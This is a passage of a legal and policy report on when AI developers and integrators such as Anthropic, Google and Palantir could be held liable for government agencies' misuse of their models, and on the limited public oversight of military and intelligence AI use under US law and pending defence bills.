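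Many prohibited uses fail this test because they are lawful. The engineer who asks Claude to improve a warhead breaches only Anthropic's usage policy, so outsiders could not sue over it. But an agency that used a model to list its online critics and then punished them would break the law, since the First Amendment protects their speech. Those critics might look for a company to sue, especially because the government is immune from many lawsuits.

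### Knowledge, control, benefit and failure to act

Courts mainly ask whether the supplier knew of the wrong, could control it, profited from it, or failed to act when it had a duty to. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains that copyright law combines these questions in two ways. A company is "vicariously" liable if it profits directly from an infringement and has the right and ability to supervise the infringer, even if it doesn't know what the infringer is doing. Courts have applied this rule to owners of venues where musicians performed songs without permission. "Contributory" liability depends more on the supplier's state of mind. Until 2026, lower courts imposed it on companies that knew of an infringement and materially contributed to it.

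A liability claim based on Anthropic's control over the Pentagon's use of Claude would have been weak, because Anthropic could neither see the requests nor stop them. Google would probably have a similar defense, because its Pentagon agreement gives it no veto. An integrator that can suspend an account has more control, unless its contract forbids it to do so. Terms that stop a supplier from enforcing its usage policy therefore weaken the case for holding it liable.

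Direct profit can be hard to prove. In a case against Cox Communications, an internet provider, a federal appeals court held that Cox did not profit directly from illegal downloads, because subscribers paid the same monthly fee whatever they did online. Even when a developer charges by the amount of text, a court might find the link between its profit and the misuse too weak. The developer earns more when an agency sends it two million social-media posts, but it would earn just as much from two million customer complaints.

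Outside copyright, vicarious liability mostly holds employers liable for what their staff do, and seldom holds suppliers liable for what their customers do. But a supplier can become liable as the customer's agent. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites Mobley v. Workday, in which a federal court in California allowed a claim to proceed that a company whose AI screened job applicants had acted as the employer's agent. An integrator might face a similar claim if its tool took over a decision that officials used to make, such as who should lose a benefit.

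A supplier that merely fails to act is usually not liable, because liability for inaction normally requires a separate duty to act, which a statute or contract may impose.

### Supplying a service that most people use lawfully

Three recent Supreme Court decisions make it hard to hold a company liable for supplying something with many lawful uses. In Twitter v. Taamneh (2023), the family of a man who died in an Islamic State attack in Istanbul sued Twitter, Google and Facebook. The family alleged that the companies knew the group used their platforms to recruit and raise money, and that they did too little to remove its posts. The Court ruled unanimously for the companies, describing their relationship with the group's supporters as "arm's length, passive, and largely indifferent", the same as their relationship with other users.

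Smith & Wesson v. Mexico (2025) concerned a longer supply chain. Mexico accused American gun makers of aiding dealers who sold weapons to traffickers. The makers sold to independent distributors, who sold to the dealers. The Court again ruled unanimously for the companies, finding that Mexico had given no reason to think the makers paid attention to individual dealers "two levels down" (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson*, 2025).

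The Court contrasted both cases with Direct Sales Co. v. United States (1943), in which a mail-order pharmacy supplied a small-town doctor with at least 300 times as much morphine as an ordinary doctor needed. The pharmacy gave him discounts on his largest orders and used high-pressure sales methods, even though federal officials had warned it that lawbreaking doctors were buying drugs from it. The Court upheld the pharmacy's conviction because the pharmacy had actively promoted the crime.

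The latest decision, *Cox Communications, Inc., et al. v. Sony Music Entertainment et al* (2026), concerned a supplier that had received specific warnings. Sony and other music companies hired a firm to trace illegal file-sharing to particular internet connections. The firm sent Cox 163,148 notices over about two years. Under Cox's policy, a subscriber could lose all service after 13 notices, but according to Sony, Cox cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement while cutting off hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded Sony $1 billion.

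On 25 March 2026, the Supreme Court reversed the finding that Cox was liable. A provider now commits contributory infringement only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. A copyright owner can prove this by showing that the provider encouraged infringement, or that the service was "tailored" to it and had no substantial lawful use. Knowing about infringement and doing too little to prevent it is not enough. Cox's warnings and suspensions were also evidence that it had discouraged infringement.

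Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed with the result but thought the majority's rule was too narrow. She would have kept ordinary aiding-and-abetting claims available in copyright cases. In such claims, courts can sometimes infer intent from knowledge, for instance when someone hands over a gun knowing for certain that the recipient will shoot somebody. Cox knew which connection an infringer had used, but not who the infringer was. Sotomayor noted that infringers are even harder to identify on connections with many users, such as those on military bases.

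A developer that supplies Claude to Palantir is in much the same position as Cox supplying internet service to a base. The developer may know that someone on the platform is likely to misuse the model, but not who. Palantir can identify the analyst from its logs.

Suppose Anthropic learned that a particular agency was using Claude to compile an unlawful list of critics. The ruling in Cox covers only copyright, so the general rules on aiding and abetting would apply. If Anthropic kept supplying the same model to everyone on the same terms, it would probably not be liable, though the people on the list could use Sotomayor's reasoning to argue otherwise. Palantir would be at greater risk of liability if its engineers had written the function that scored the posts, or repaired it after learning what it was for, because they would then have actively helped with a specific wrong.

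### Three sets of rules for online services

Legislatures have also written special rules for intermediaries, companies that carry or store other people's material. The US copyright "safe harbour" in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 protects a service that meets certain conditions. To qualify, for example, a video site must remove a video after a valid notice from the copyright owner. It must also have a policy of terminating repeat infringers in appropriate circumstances and apply it reasonably. A company that ignores the conditions loses the safe harbour but does not become liable for that reason alone, as the Supreme Court confirmed in Cox.

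Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. A service generally keeps this protection even after it learns that a post is defamatory. The protection does not apply to federal criminal prosecutions or copyright claims.

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) covers all kinds of illegal content and protects services from liability according to their function. Keller and Barata's *Digital Services Act (DSA)* traces this structure to an EU directive of 2000. A "mere conduit", such as an internet provider, is not liable for what it transmits if it does not start the transmission, choose the recipient or alter the content. A caching service, which keeps temporary copies to speed up delivery, is similarly protected under stricter conditions. A host, which stores material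 for its customers, is protected as long as it quickly removes or blocks access to anything it knows is illegal. Article 8, reproduced in Eduverse's *Liability exemptions and no general monitoring*, bars governments from imposing a general duty to monitor on any of these services.

Under the Act's notice-and-action rules, anyone can report illegal content to a host. The host is treated as knowing about the content if the report is precise enough for a careful host to recognise the illegality without a detailed legal study. The host must then decide what to do, and must usually give the customer reasons if it restricts anything.

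| | US copyright safe harbour | Section 230 | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Users' copyright infringement | Most civil claims over other people's content | All illegal content |
| Duty to look for wrongdoing | None | None | None in general |
| What a host must do on learning of it | Remove the material, and end repeat infringers' access where appropriate | Usually nothing | Remove or block the material quickly |
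| What a developer or integrator could expect after learning of an agency's misuse | No help unless the misuse infringes copyright | Probably no protection for text the model wrote | Protection, if any, for the customer's stored material, but only if it acts |

### Why a supplier might prefer not to look

A rule that makes suppliers liable when they know about misuse gives them a reason not to look for it. For example, in 1991 a US federal court held that the online service CompuServe was not liable for a defamatory newsletter because it had not reviewed the contents. In 1995, a New York court held that its rival Prodigy could be liable for a defamatory post because Prodigy screened its message boards and so resembled a publisher. Together, the rulings put a company that screened its boards at greater legal risk than one that ignored them. Congress passed Section 230 the following year, partly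 to remove this deterrent to screening.

A developer faces a similar choice with government customers. The gun makers won partly because Mexico could not show that they monitored individual dealers. Each question Anthropic asked Palantir about a particular operation would weaken that defence, and the answer might give Anthropic the specific knowledge that was missing in all three Supreme Court cases. The dispute over the Maduro raid had already given Anthropic a commercial reason to ask fewer questions.

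One solution is to protect companies that monitor in good faith. Section 230 shields a service from civil liability for removing material it honestly considers objectionable. Under the Digital Services Act, a host does not lose its liability exemption merely because it investigates voluntarily, provided it does so diligently and in good faith. But the host must still act on what it finds, so a European supplier that doesn't want to confront a valuable customer has some reason not to read the prompts.

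A duty triggered by notice reduces this problem because someone else looks for the misuse. Cox could not have avoided Sony's notices by declining to inspect its network. But a company may remove too much if it risks a lawsuit by ignoring a notice and little by obeying one. A video site might lose a few harmless clips this way, but on a military platform, excessive removal could interrupt lawful work that soldiers depend on.

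Courts can also treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. In Global-Tech v. SEB (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court said a company is wilfully blind if it believes a fact is highly probable and takes deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A developer that ordered staff to delete Palantir's warnings unread might meet that test, but one that never had access to the prompts would not.

A record of trying to prevent harm may also help a supplier in court, even if it shows that the supplier knew about the risk. In Walters v. OpenAI, a radio host sued after ChatGPT falsely linked him to an embezzlement scheme. Quinn Emanuel reports that a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because the company's extensive efforts to reduce such errors showed that it had not been negligent.

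The Cox ruling removes much of the copyright liability that suppliers faced for knowing about customers' infringement, but it also removes a reason to act on that knowledge. Sotomayor warned that an internet provider could now knowingly sell a connection to a customer whose previous provider had cut him off for piracy. Cox's lawyer conceded that knowledge alone would create no liability. If courts extended this approach to AI, a developer could read every flagged prompt without becoming liable for what it learned, even if it then did nothing.

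### A model writes its own output

All three sets of rules assume that the user supplies the harmful material and the company carries or stores it. That is only partly true of an integrator's platform. When an agency keeps files on AWS's servers, AWS is hosting the agency's information. But when Claude ranks the agency's critics by hostility, the ranking is new material that neither the agency nor AWS wrote.

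Fortune (2025) reported in October that no American court had yet decided whether Section 230 covers AI-generated content. According to Reason, former congressman Chris Cox, who co-wrote the law, thinks it does not protect AI companies for what their chatbots write. Crowell & Moring take the opposite view, citing earlier rulings that protected features such as recommendations because those features treated all content neutrally. The comparison is weak because a site that recommends a post did not write it.

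Recent decisions have mostly favoured plaintiffs. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter report that in Bouck v. Meta, a case about scam advertisements, the court accepted that text or images chosen entirely by Meta's AI tool could plausibly be "the creation of Meta". Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) cautions that this ruling came early in the case, assumed that the plaintiffs' allegations were true and does not bind other courts. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) says judges are increasingly reluctant to apply Section 230 to generative AI early in a case.

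A ruling against LiveRamp, a data company, may be closer to an integrator's work. Goldman's *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* reports that the court denied the company immunity for dossiers on individuals because it was partly responsible for creating them. Goldman dislikes the court's view that a company loses protection by "shaping" content, a term that could cover a great deal. But like LiveRamp, a platform that matches hostile posts with names and addresses produces something new from other people's information.

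Plaintiffs can try to avoid the question of liability for a customer's misuse by accusing the supplier of its own wrongdoing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* explains that the family in Garcia v. Character Technologies, whose teenage son had killed himself, argued that the chatbot was a defective product. According to Blycha and colleagues, California alleged in its November lawsuit that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards. Neither case involved a customer's deliberate misuse, but a plaintiff in a misuse case could similarly argue that the developer should have trained its model to refuse.

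The notice system fits government work even less well. Sony's contractor could find infringements by searching the internet, but outsiders cannot search a classified network, and a person on a secret list cannot send a precise notice about it. Reporters with inside sources gave Microsoft something like a notice about Unit 8200, but a legal duty that depends on leaks would work only occasionally.

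### When the supplier was following the government's orders

When the customer is the US government, federal law sometimes protects contractors from lawsuits over work the government ordered. The main defence for makers of equipment comes from Boyle v. United Technologies (1988). A Marine helicopter pilot drowned after a crash, and his father argued that the escape hatch should have opened inward, but the government's contract required it to open outward. The Supreme Court held that federal law overrides state liability rules if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the supplier warned the government of dangers that the supplier knew about but the government did not.

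The Court explained the limits of this defence in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp. et al* (2026). In 2016, a Taliban operative who worked for one of Fluor's subcontractors at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan built a bomb with tools borrowed on the base. He killed five people and wounded 17, including Winston Hencely, a soldier who had tried to question him. The Army found that Fluor had failed to supervise and escort the man as its contract required. On 22 April, the Court ruled 6–3 that Hencely's negligence suit against Fluor could proceed, because the military had neither ordered nor authorised the alleged failures.

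Working in a war zone therefore does not automatically protect a contractor from liability. Under the ruling, a contractor may still have a defence if the military made the disputed decision. Palantir would have a strong argument if survivors sued it over a target that officers had chosen, but a much weaker one if its software had changed the coordinates by mistake.

Hencely may also make contractors wary of promising to supervise people. The case against Fluor depended heavily on its alleged neglect of supervision duties it had accepted. An integrator that promised to review suspicious prompts and then ignored them could face a similar claim, whereas one that had promised nothing could argue that it had no such duty. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) reported that defence contractors were likely to reconsider their approach to risk and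 pricing.

### Boyle's conditions for a developer

A developer would often fail the requirement for approved specifications. The Supreme Court repeated in Hencely that the defence generally does not cover a "stock model", a product the government buys as is. The commercial Claude that the CDC used fits that description. Claude Gov is less of a stock model, but no public evidence shows that the government approved precise specifications for what it should refuse.

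The defence works better for a feature the government specifically ordered. If officials used their agreement with Google to have a particular safety filter removed, and its absence led to an injury, Google could argue that the government had chosen the feature in dispute.

Google could easily show that it had followed that instruction. It would be harder to prove that a model met a broader specification, because small changes in a prompt's wording can change the model's answer. A model might meet a requirement to refuse no more than 1 per cent of test requests, but that would prove little about the one answer that caused the harm. The government would also have to approve each new version.

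In Boyle, the Court made warning the government a condition of the contractor's defence because a supplier might otherwise hide a danger to keep its contract. This condition favours a developer that tests its models thoroughly and tells the government about their weaknesses. But it covers only dangers the supplier knows about, so a developer that tests less has less to disclose.

### Boyle's conditions for an integrator

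An integrator is more likely to have detailed specifications, because agencies often decide which data, tools and permissions a platform should have. If an agency ordered Palantir to let a tool edit records without user confirmation, and a wrong edit harmed someone, the order would support Palantir's defence. If the agency ordered only "a tool to update records", Palantir could have added a confirmation step without breaking the contract. The Court made the same point in Boyle with the example of an air conditioner. If the government specifies only the cooling capacity, the maker can satisfy both the contract and a state's safety rule.

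Palantir could probably prove conformity more easily than Anthropic could, because settings and permissions can be checked against a written specification and the platform logs what happened. A fault in the model would complicate this, since Palantir would have to show that the platform as a whole met its specification.

Warning customers is harder for an integrator because the developer has much of the relevant knowledge. Palantir would not lose the defence for failing to mention a weakness that Anthropic had never disclosed to it. But if Anthropic told Palantir that Claude often misread handwritten addresses, and Palantir did not tell an agency that used Claude to plan raids, Palantir would fail the condition.

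The condition does little about deliberate misuse. An agency that sets out to compile a list of critics already knows what it is doing, so Palantir would have nothing to warn it about, except perhaps that the project was illegal.

### Unlawful orders

Boyle concerned a contract to buy equipment. Hosting a model and helping officials use it look more like services, for which the relevant defence comes from Yearsley v. W. A. Ross Construction (1940). In that case, a contractor built dikes on the Missouri River for the government, and the work washed away part of a farm. The Court held that the contractor was not liable for carrying out the government's will unless it had exceeded its authority or the government could not validly grant that authority.

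In GEO Group v. Menocal, the Supreme Court held that Yearsley is a defence to liability, not an immunity from being sued. According to FindLaw's text of the ruling, dated 25 February 2026, people held at a private immigration detention centre in Colorado sued GEO, which ran it. They said GEO made detainees clean common areas without pay under threat of solitary confinement, and paid a dollar a day for other work. GEO argued that its government contract protected it from the lawsuit. The trial judge found that the contract contained no instruction to adopt these policies, and GEO tried to appeal at once. All nine justices agreed that GEO had to wait until the case was over. The majority also said the defence never protects unlawful conduct.

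If a supplier accepts the Pentagon's "any lawful use" term and a surveillance project turns out to be illegal, Yearsley does not protect the supplier, because the agency had no valid authority to order the project. A court may rule the project illegal years after the agency decided it was lawful. The victims would still have to prove that the supplier took part in the wrong, which Taamneh and Cox make difficult. An integrator whose staff had helped build the system would be more exposed to liability than the developer.

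The principle is old. In Hencely, the Supreme Court cited an 1804 case about a navy captain who had seized a Danish ship on orders that went beyond what Congress allowed. He had acted in good faith but had to pay the owner damages.

### Secret evidence

Many cases about classified systems would probably never reach these questions. The government can invoke the state secrets privilege to keep evidence out of court when disclosure would endanger national security. If neither side can argue its case safely without the evidence, the judge may dismiss the suit.

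Five men sued Jeppesen Dataplan, a Boeing subsidiary, alleging that it had arranged flights on which the CIA sent them to be tortured abroad. The government intervened to invoke the state secrets privilege, and in 2010 a federal appeals court dismissed the case by six votes to five. The privilege might also protect an AI supplier sued over a secret surveillance programme. But only the government can invoke it, so a developer that had fallen out with the Pentagon, as Anthropic has, could not count on that protection.

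In his dissent in Hencely, Justice Samuel Alito worried that if such cases go ahead, Fluor might demand sensitive documents and question commanders to show that the military was to blame. An AI supplier would have a similar incentive, since its best defence would often be that an official had ordered the use.

Congress can also protect suppliers from liability retroactively. Customers sued AT&T and other telephone companies for helping with warrantless surveillance after the September 11 attacks. A 2008 law allowed courts to dismiss the suits if the attorney general certified that officials had told the companies the programme was lawful. AI suppliers might hope for similar protection, but a future Congress would have to grant it.

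### False assurances to the government

The False Claims Act creates a different risk by making a company liable if it knowingly submits a false claim for government payment or knowingly makes a false statement that matters to such a claim. The government can recover three times its loss plus a penalty for each claim. A whistleblower, such as an employee, can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered.

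Contractors have already paid to settle such claims over cybersecurity. In May 2025, for example, Raytheon, its parent RTX and a related business agreed to pay $8.4 million over allegations that Raytheon had not met cybersecurity requirements in defence contracts. An integrator could face a similar claim about its suppliers. Suppose Palantir attested to an agency that no one at the model's host could read prompts, although it knew that some of the host's employees could. If the agency paid partly because of that assurance, Palantir could owe triple damages, and the host might also be liable if it had knowingly supplied the false statement. GSA's new clause makes such cases more likely because it requires prime contractors to document their suppliers' compliance and report material violations within 72 hours.

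An honest mistake does not make a supplier liable under the Act. But "knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, so Palantir would risk liability if it signed the attestation while avoiding evidence that it was wrong. The Act therefore removes some of the incentive not to look, at least for facts that a supplier has vouched for. A contract could use this by requiring an integrator to certify that it had reviewed the platform's warnings. Signing without reading the warnings would then be riskier for the integrator than reading them.

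The Act protects the government's money, however, so it is of little use when the government is the wrongdoer. If an agency's leaders ordered the list of critics, Palantir did not deceive them by supplying it. In Universal Health Services v. Escobar (2016), the Supreme Court also held that when the government pays a claim in full despite knowing that the contractor broke a requirement, the payment is strong evidence that the requirement was not material. If an agency ignored a ban on surveillance and kept paying its suppliers, it would weaken any later claim that they had cheated it.

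## Who checks the use when the user is the government?

Suppose an agency's leaders decide to use a model to list the agency's online critics. They are the customer, their staff are the users, and they control the platform's logs. Their lawyers decide first whether the project is legal. Anyone inside the agency who investigated the project would be investigating their own superiors.

Cloud security, telephone regulation and liability law offer only limited help, because each depends on a public authority outside the supply chain. An independent assessor tests a cloud provider's controls, the FCC penalised Lingo, and the courts decided whether Cox had to pay Sony. When the user is a government agency, the outside authority has to be another part of the government, such as Congress, a court or an inspector general. That authority also has to find out about the use, which may be secret.

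### Should a company limit what the state may do?

The Pentagon's position assumes that officials who answer to voters should decide how the country fights and spies, and that the law already limits what they may decide. On this view, a supplier that adds its own limits takes a public decision into private hands. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said in a January speech that responsible AI meant truthful AI, used securely and "within the laws governing the activities of the department" (quoted in Hendrix, 2026, *How to Think About the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*). Thayer (2026), in *In Claude We Trust?*, adds that Anthropic's bans are extremely vague, which gives the company power whenever somebody has to interpret them. He fears that Anthropic could use the same leverage against contractors such as Palantir, and says limits on surveillance should come from Congress.

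But a legal limit restrains officials only if somebody else can enforce it. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, whom Hendrix interviewed, also questions whether the disputed uses are lawful. He thinks mass analysis of Americans' personal data conflicts with the Fourth Amendment, and doubts that autonomous weapons can distinguish civilians from military targets as the law of war requires. Officials often settle such questions in secret, so voters can't hold them accountable for their decisions.

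Anthropic argues that the law on surveillance has not caught up with AI. An agency can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and a model can combine them into a profile of almost anyone. On weapons, the company argues that current models are not reliable enough to choose and attack targets without a person involved.

Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations told Hendrix that she admired the refusal to take part in mass surveillance but did not understand how Anthropic would monitor it. Anthropic might discover, for example, that its model powered 90 per cent of the country's licence-plate readers. The argument about weapons applies only while models are too unreliable, and they are improving quickly. If one became reliable enough, somebody would have to decide that the ban should end. Independent testers could judge this better than a company that sells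 the model or a department that wants to use it.

Civil-liberties groups mostly agree with Anthropic that the law has gaps, but they want Congress and the courts to fix them. In the brief filed with ACLU and CDT's *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), the two groups argue that "all lawful uses" is too weak a limit while the law has so many gaps, and they support Anthropic's demands in the meantime. Toh goes further and says Congress should write the substantive rules, because a company cannot be relied on to enforce constitutional limits on the Defense Department.

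But Congress has been slow to act, as Duffy complains, and agencies can stretch whatever it passes. ACLU and CDT themselves point out that the National Security Agency (NSA) relied on the word "relevant" in one statute to collect records of virtually every American phone call. A new law on AI surveillance would need an enforcer who could find out how agencies were interpreting it.

Palantir's leaders have generally sided with elected government. Its chief executive, Alex Karp, argued in the Washington Post in 2019 that technology executives should not make public policy. In the company's 2020 share prospectus, he wrote that Silicon Valley's engineers may know more than most people about building software, but not about how to organise society or what justice requires. Palantir still chooses its customers, and the prospectus ruled out working with the Chinese Communist Party. On this view,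 an integrator decides which governments to serve and then leaves policy to them.

Karp's argument is a reasonable answer to someone who wants Palantir to veto a lawful policy. It doesn't settle what Palantir should do when an official breaks the law, because reporting a crime isn't making policy.

### The data that agencies buy

The ACLU and CDT trace the main gap in surveillance law to the Stored Communications Act of 1986. That law requires an agency to get a warrant, court order or subpoena to demand certain records from companies that carry or store communications. It does not cover data brokers, who sell records collected through phones and other connected devices. The Pentagon says its purchases of such records also fall outside the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), the main statute on intelligence wiretaps.

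The Constitution may offer more protection, but the government reads it narrowly. In Carpenter v. United States (2018), the Supreme Court held that investigators needed a warrant to obtain seven days of a phone's past locations from a telephone company. The Defense Intelligence Agency says the ruling was narrow and does not address buying data. A 2016 Pentagon manual lets staff collect "publicly available" information about Americans, including anything the public can buy, if they reasonably believe a department function requires it.

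AI makes purchased data much more revealing. Suppose an agency buys a file of phone movements without names. A phone that spends every night at one house probably belongs to someone who lives there, so software can match it to an address list, and then to browsing records and social-media posts. The agency could profile a whole city this way without asking a judge. According to the ACLU and CDT, several parts of the Pentagon, including the NSA, have already bought records that can reveal Americans' web browsing.

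In April 2024, the House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped agencies from buying many records they would otherwise need a court order to obtain. The Senate did not pass it.

### The directive on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires commanders and operators to be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. As Toh points out, it does not ban fully autonomous weapons. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold explain in *The NDAA* (2026) that three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before deployment. The deputy defence secretary can waive these reviews when there is an urgent military need.

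The reviews may not cover a language model at all. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* applies its strictest review to weapons that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Software that ranks 1,000 sites for an officer to approve probably falls outside that definition, however little time the officer spends on each one. A stand-alone bill in the U.S. Congress uses a broader definition, which includes weapon systems that can "identify, select, or engage" targets by themselves, but it would cover a ranking tool in Palantir's platform only if the tool counted as part of a weapon system.

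President Trump's June order required the Pentagon to update its autonomous weapons policy by early September and review it every year after that. A week after the order, Senator Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth about the danger of fielding weapons faster, shortening tests or reducing human judgment. He also asked whether the Pentagon's new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

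Congress now gets more information about the directive, but the Pentagon can still change it. The Pentagon must brief the defence committees within 30 days of any change, and report each year until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. Under the 2026 defence act, it must also notify the committees within 30 days of a waiver and explain the reason. Basumallik and colleagues note that the act does not require another notice if a waiver lasts longer than expected. The committees therefore learn about most decisions only after the Pentagon has made them.

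### What the overseers can see

Other public bodies can examine parts of an agency's AI use, but several have lost staff or independence since January 2025.

| Overseer | What it can examine | Main limit | Change since 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors general | An agency's records, including classified ones | They recommend action but cannot order it | President Trump dismissed about 17 in January 2025, including the Pentagon's |
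| Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court | Surveillance that requires approval under FISA | Data purchases, in the Pentagon's view, need no approval | None in its basic role |
| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Counterterrorism programmes that affect privacy | It can only advise | The president removed three members in January 2025, leaving it without a quorum |
| Pentagon's operational testing office | Weapons and other major systems in realistic conditions | It tests performance, not whether each later use is lawful | Hegseth cut its staff by about half in May 2025 |
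| Congressional committees | Budgets, classified briefings and witnesses | They depend heavily on what agencies disclose | New notices about weapons waivers |
| Public AI inventories | Civilian agencies' lists of AI uses | The Pentagon and intelligence agencies are exempt | The White House kept the requirement in 2025 |

A federal judge ruled in September 2025 that the president had dismissed the inspectors general unlawfully, but did not reinstate them. Their successors can still investigate, but they know the president may dismiss them too if they displease him. That same month, Hegseth promised to end anonymous complaints in the military's inspector-general system, a change that could discourage an analyst from reporting a commander.

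The Pentagon's latest budget request would shrink the testing office further, cutting its funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The proposed cut weakens the Pentagon's case against private limits on weapons, because the office is one of the few bodies that could show whether a model is reliable enough to operate without those limits.

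Public inventories can give outsiders projects to ask about. The ACLU and CDT, for example, used entries from the Department of Homeland Security and its immigration agency to show that officials use AI to assess travellers and find enforcement leads. But inventories don't record individual requests, and they would reveal a list of critics only if the agency described it honestly.

The 2026 defence act requires the Pentagon to develop a standard way of assessing AI models and reviewing proposed uses, and to assess its major systems by January 2028. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, so a surveillance tool for 20 analysts could be left out of that assessment. Basumallik and colleagues warn that some of the most consequential systems may have fewer than 500 users.

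Courts can stop an unlawful programme only if somebody brings a case. In Clapper v. Amnesty International (2013), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to foreign-intelligence surveillance because the plaintiffs could not show that the government was likely to intercept their own communications. People on a secret list of critics would have the same problem, even before the government invoked the state secrets privilege.

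The June memorandum puts more responsibility on the agencies. The White House says commanders, directors and agency heads remain "responsible and accountable" for civil liberties at every level. This establishes who is to blame for a violation but doesn't appoint anyone to investigate it. The memorandum also requires agencies that grant waivers to suppliers to report them within the executive branch, to the president's science and national-security advisers, according to Small Wars Journal (2026).

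### The 2027 defence bill

New limits would most likely come through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), an annual law on military policy. In *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, Field (2026) interprets the House and Senate versions partly as attempts to check the Pentagon's power over policy. Neither version had become law by early December 2026.

By mid-October, the full House had passed its bill, but only a committee had approved the Senate's (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). A vote to move the Senate bill towards debate had failed in July, with 50 senators in favour and 46 against (U.S. Senate, 2026, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*). In November, Democrats were still trying to remove a provision on technology cooperation with Israel (Ioanes, 2026, *Democrats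 push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill*). The AI provisions could also change before a final vote.

The Senate committee's version has the more detailed weapons rules. It would require systems to let people supervise and stop them, and to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. It would also create a central record of failures and near misses, and ban the use of AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Senator Mark Kelly's amendment would ensure that humans keep authority over lethal force.

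The targeting records would help an investigator most. If officers had approved hundreds of strikes almost automatically, the records might show what the system had recommended and why. But the Arms Control Association notes that the protections against domestic surveillance in the committee's text are less specific than those in rival Democratic bills. The Pentagon would therefore keep more of its present freedom over surveillance than it would under those bills.

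The House version would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons. The policy would have to include a way to identify the people responsible for authorising, supervising and ending each use of force. This could make it easier to hold an officer accountable, though it sets fewer limits on the weapon itself. The House Armed Services Committee's subcommittee draft also included a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities.

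Another proposal, a bill from Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, would impose reporting duties on suppliers. The Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act would cover companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million that meet certain other conditions. They would have to report security incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights, within 72 hours, and worrying model behaviour within seven days of finding it to be material, according to Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*. They would also have to certify at least every 90 days that their information was still accurate.

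*Senate Bill 4784* (2026), the U.S. Senate's version of the NDAA, has a section with a very similar title, so the proposal could pass as part of the larger bill. It would help the Pentagon discover a dishonest supplier, but the reports would go to the Pentagon itself. The proposal would not give a developer that noticed signs of unlawful surveillance by the department an independent body to tell. A developer that supplied a model only through Palantir might not be covered, because it might have no Pentagon deal of its own.

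In late October, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, was still calling for stronger AI safeguards in the bill (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*).

### Could an integrator report to an inspector general?

Anthropic's question to Palantir about the Maduro raid alarmed the Pentagon partly because it came from a private company. An inspector general would be a less threatening recipient of usage data. The office is part of the government, employs people with security clearances and can ask an official what a project is for. It also has a statutory right to the agency's records, so the secrecy rules that keep usage data from developers should be less of an obstacle.

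Parts of this arrangement already exist. Federal purchasing rules require many contractors to tell an agency's inspector general if they find credible evidence of certain crimes connected with a contract, such as fraud or bribery by their own staff or subcontractors. A 1998 law lets employees of intelligence agencies and their contractors take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general and then to Congress. Another law protects employees of most Pentagon contractors from retaliation for reporting a violation of law related to a contract.

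A new clause could extend the company's duty to cover crimes by the customer. Palantir's platform might send every serious classifier warning about possible unlawful surveillance directly to the inspector general, along with the prompt, the project and the name of the official who approved it. Palantir's staff would not have to read the prompt or decide whether to accuse a customer. Anthropic might receive only a yearly count of confirmed violations, so it could judge whether its safeguards were working without learning about any operation.

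The inspector general's office would need enough staff to read the warnings. GenAI.mil has had two million weekly users, and on a platform that size, a system that flagged one user in 10,000 each week would produce 200 cases a week. Most would probably be false alarms. The classifiers would also miss projects whose individual prompts look harmless, such as the list of critics, unless they could examine the whole workflow.

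This route would do little to enforce a developer's own rules. An inspector general can investigate illegal surveillance or a breach of agency policy, but has little reason to pursue a lawful use that only Anthropic forbids. An inspector general could act on the warhead request, for example, only if the agency's contract or rules also banned it.

The defence secretary can also cite national security to stop the Pentagon's inspector general from investigating certain intelligence and operational matters. The inspector general must then tell Congress, but the secretary's decision may still end the inquiry. A secretary who had ordered the prohibited use would have a strong reason to block it.

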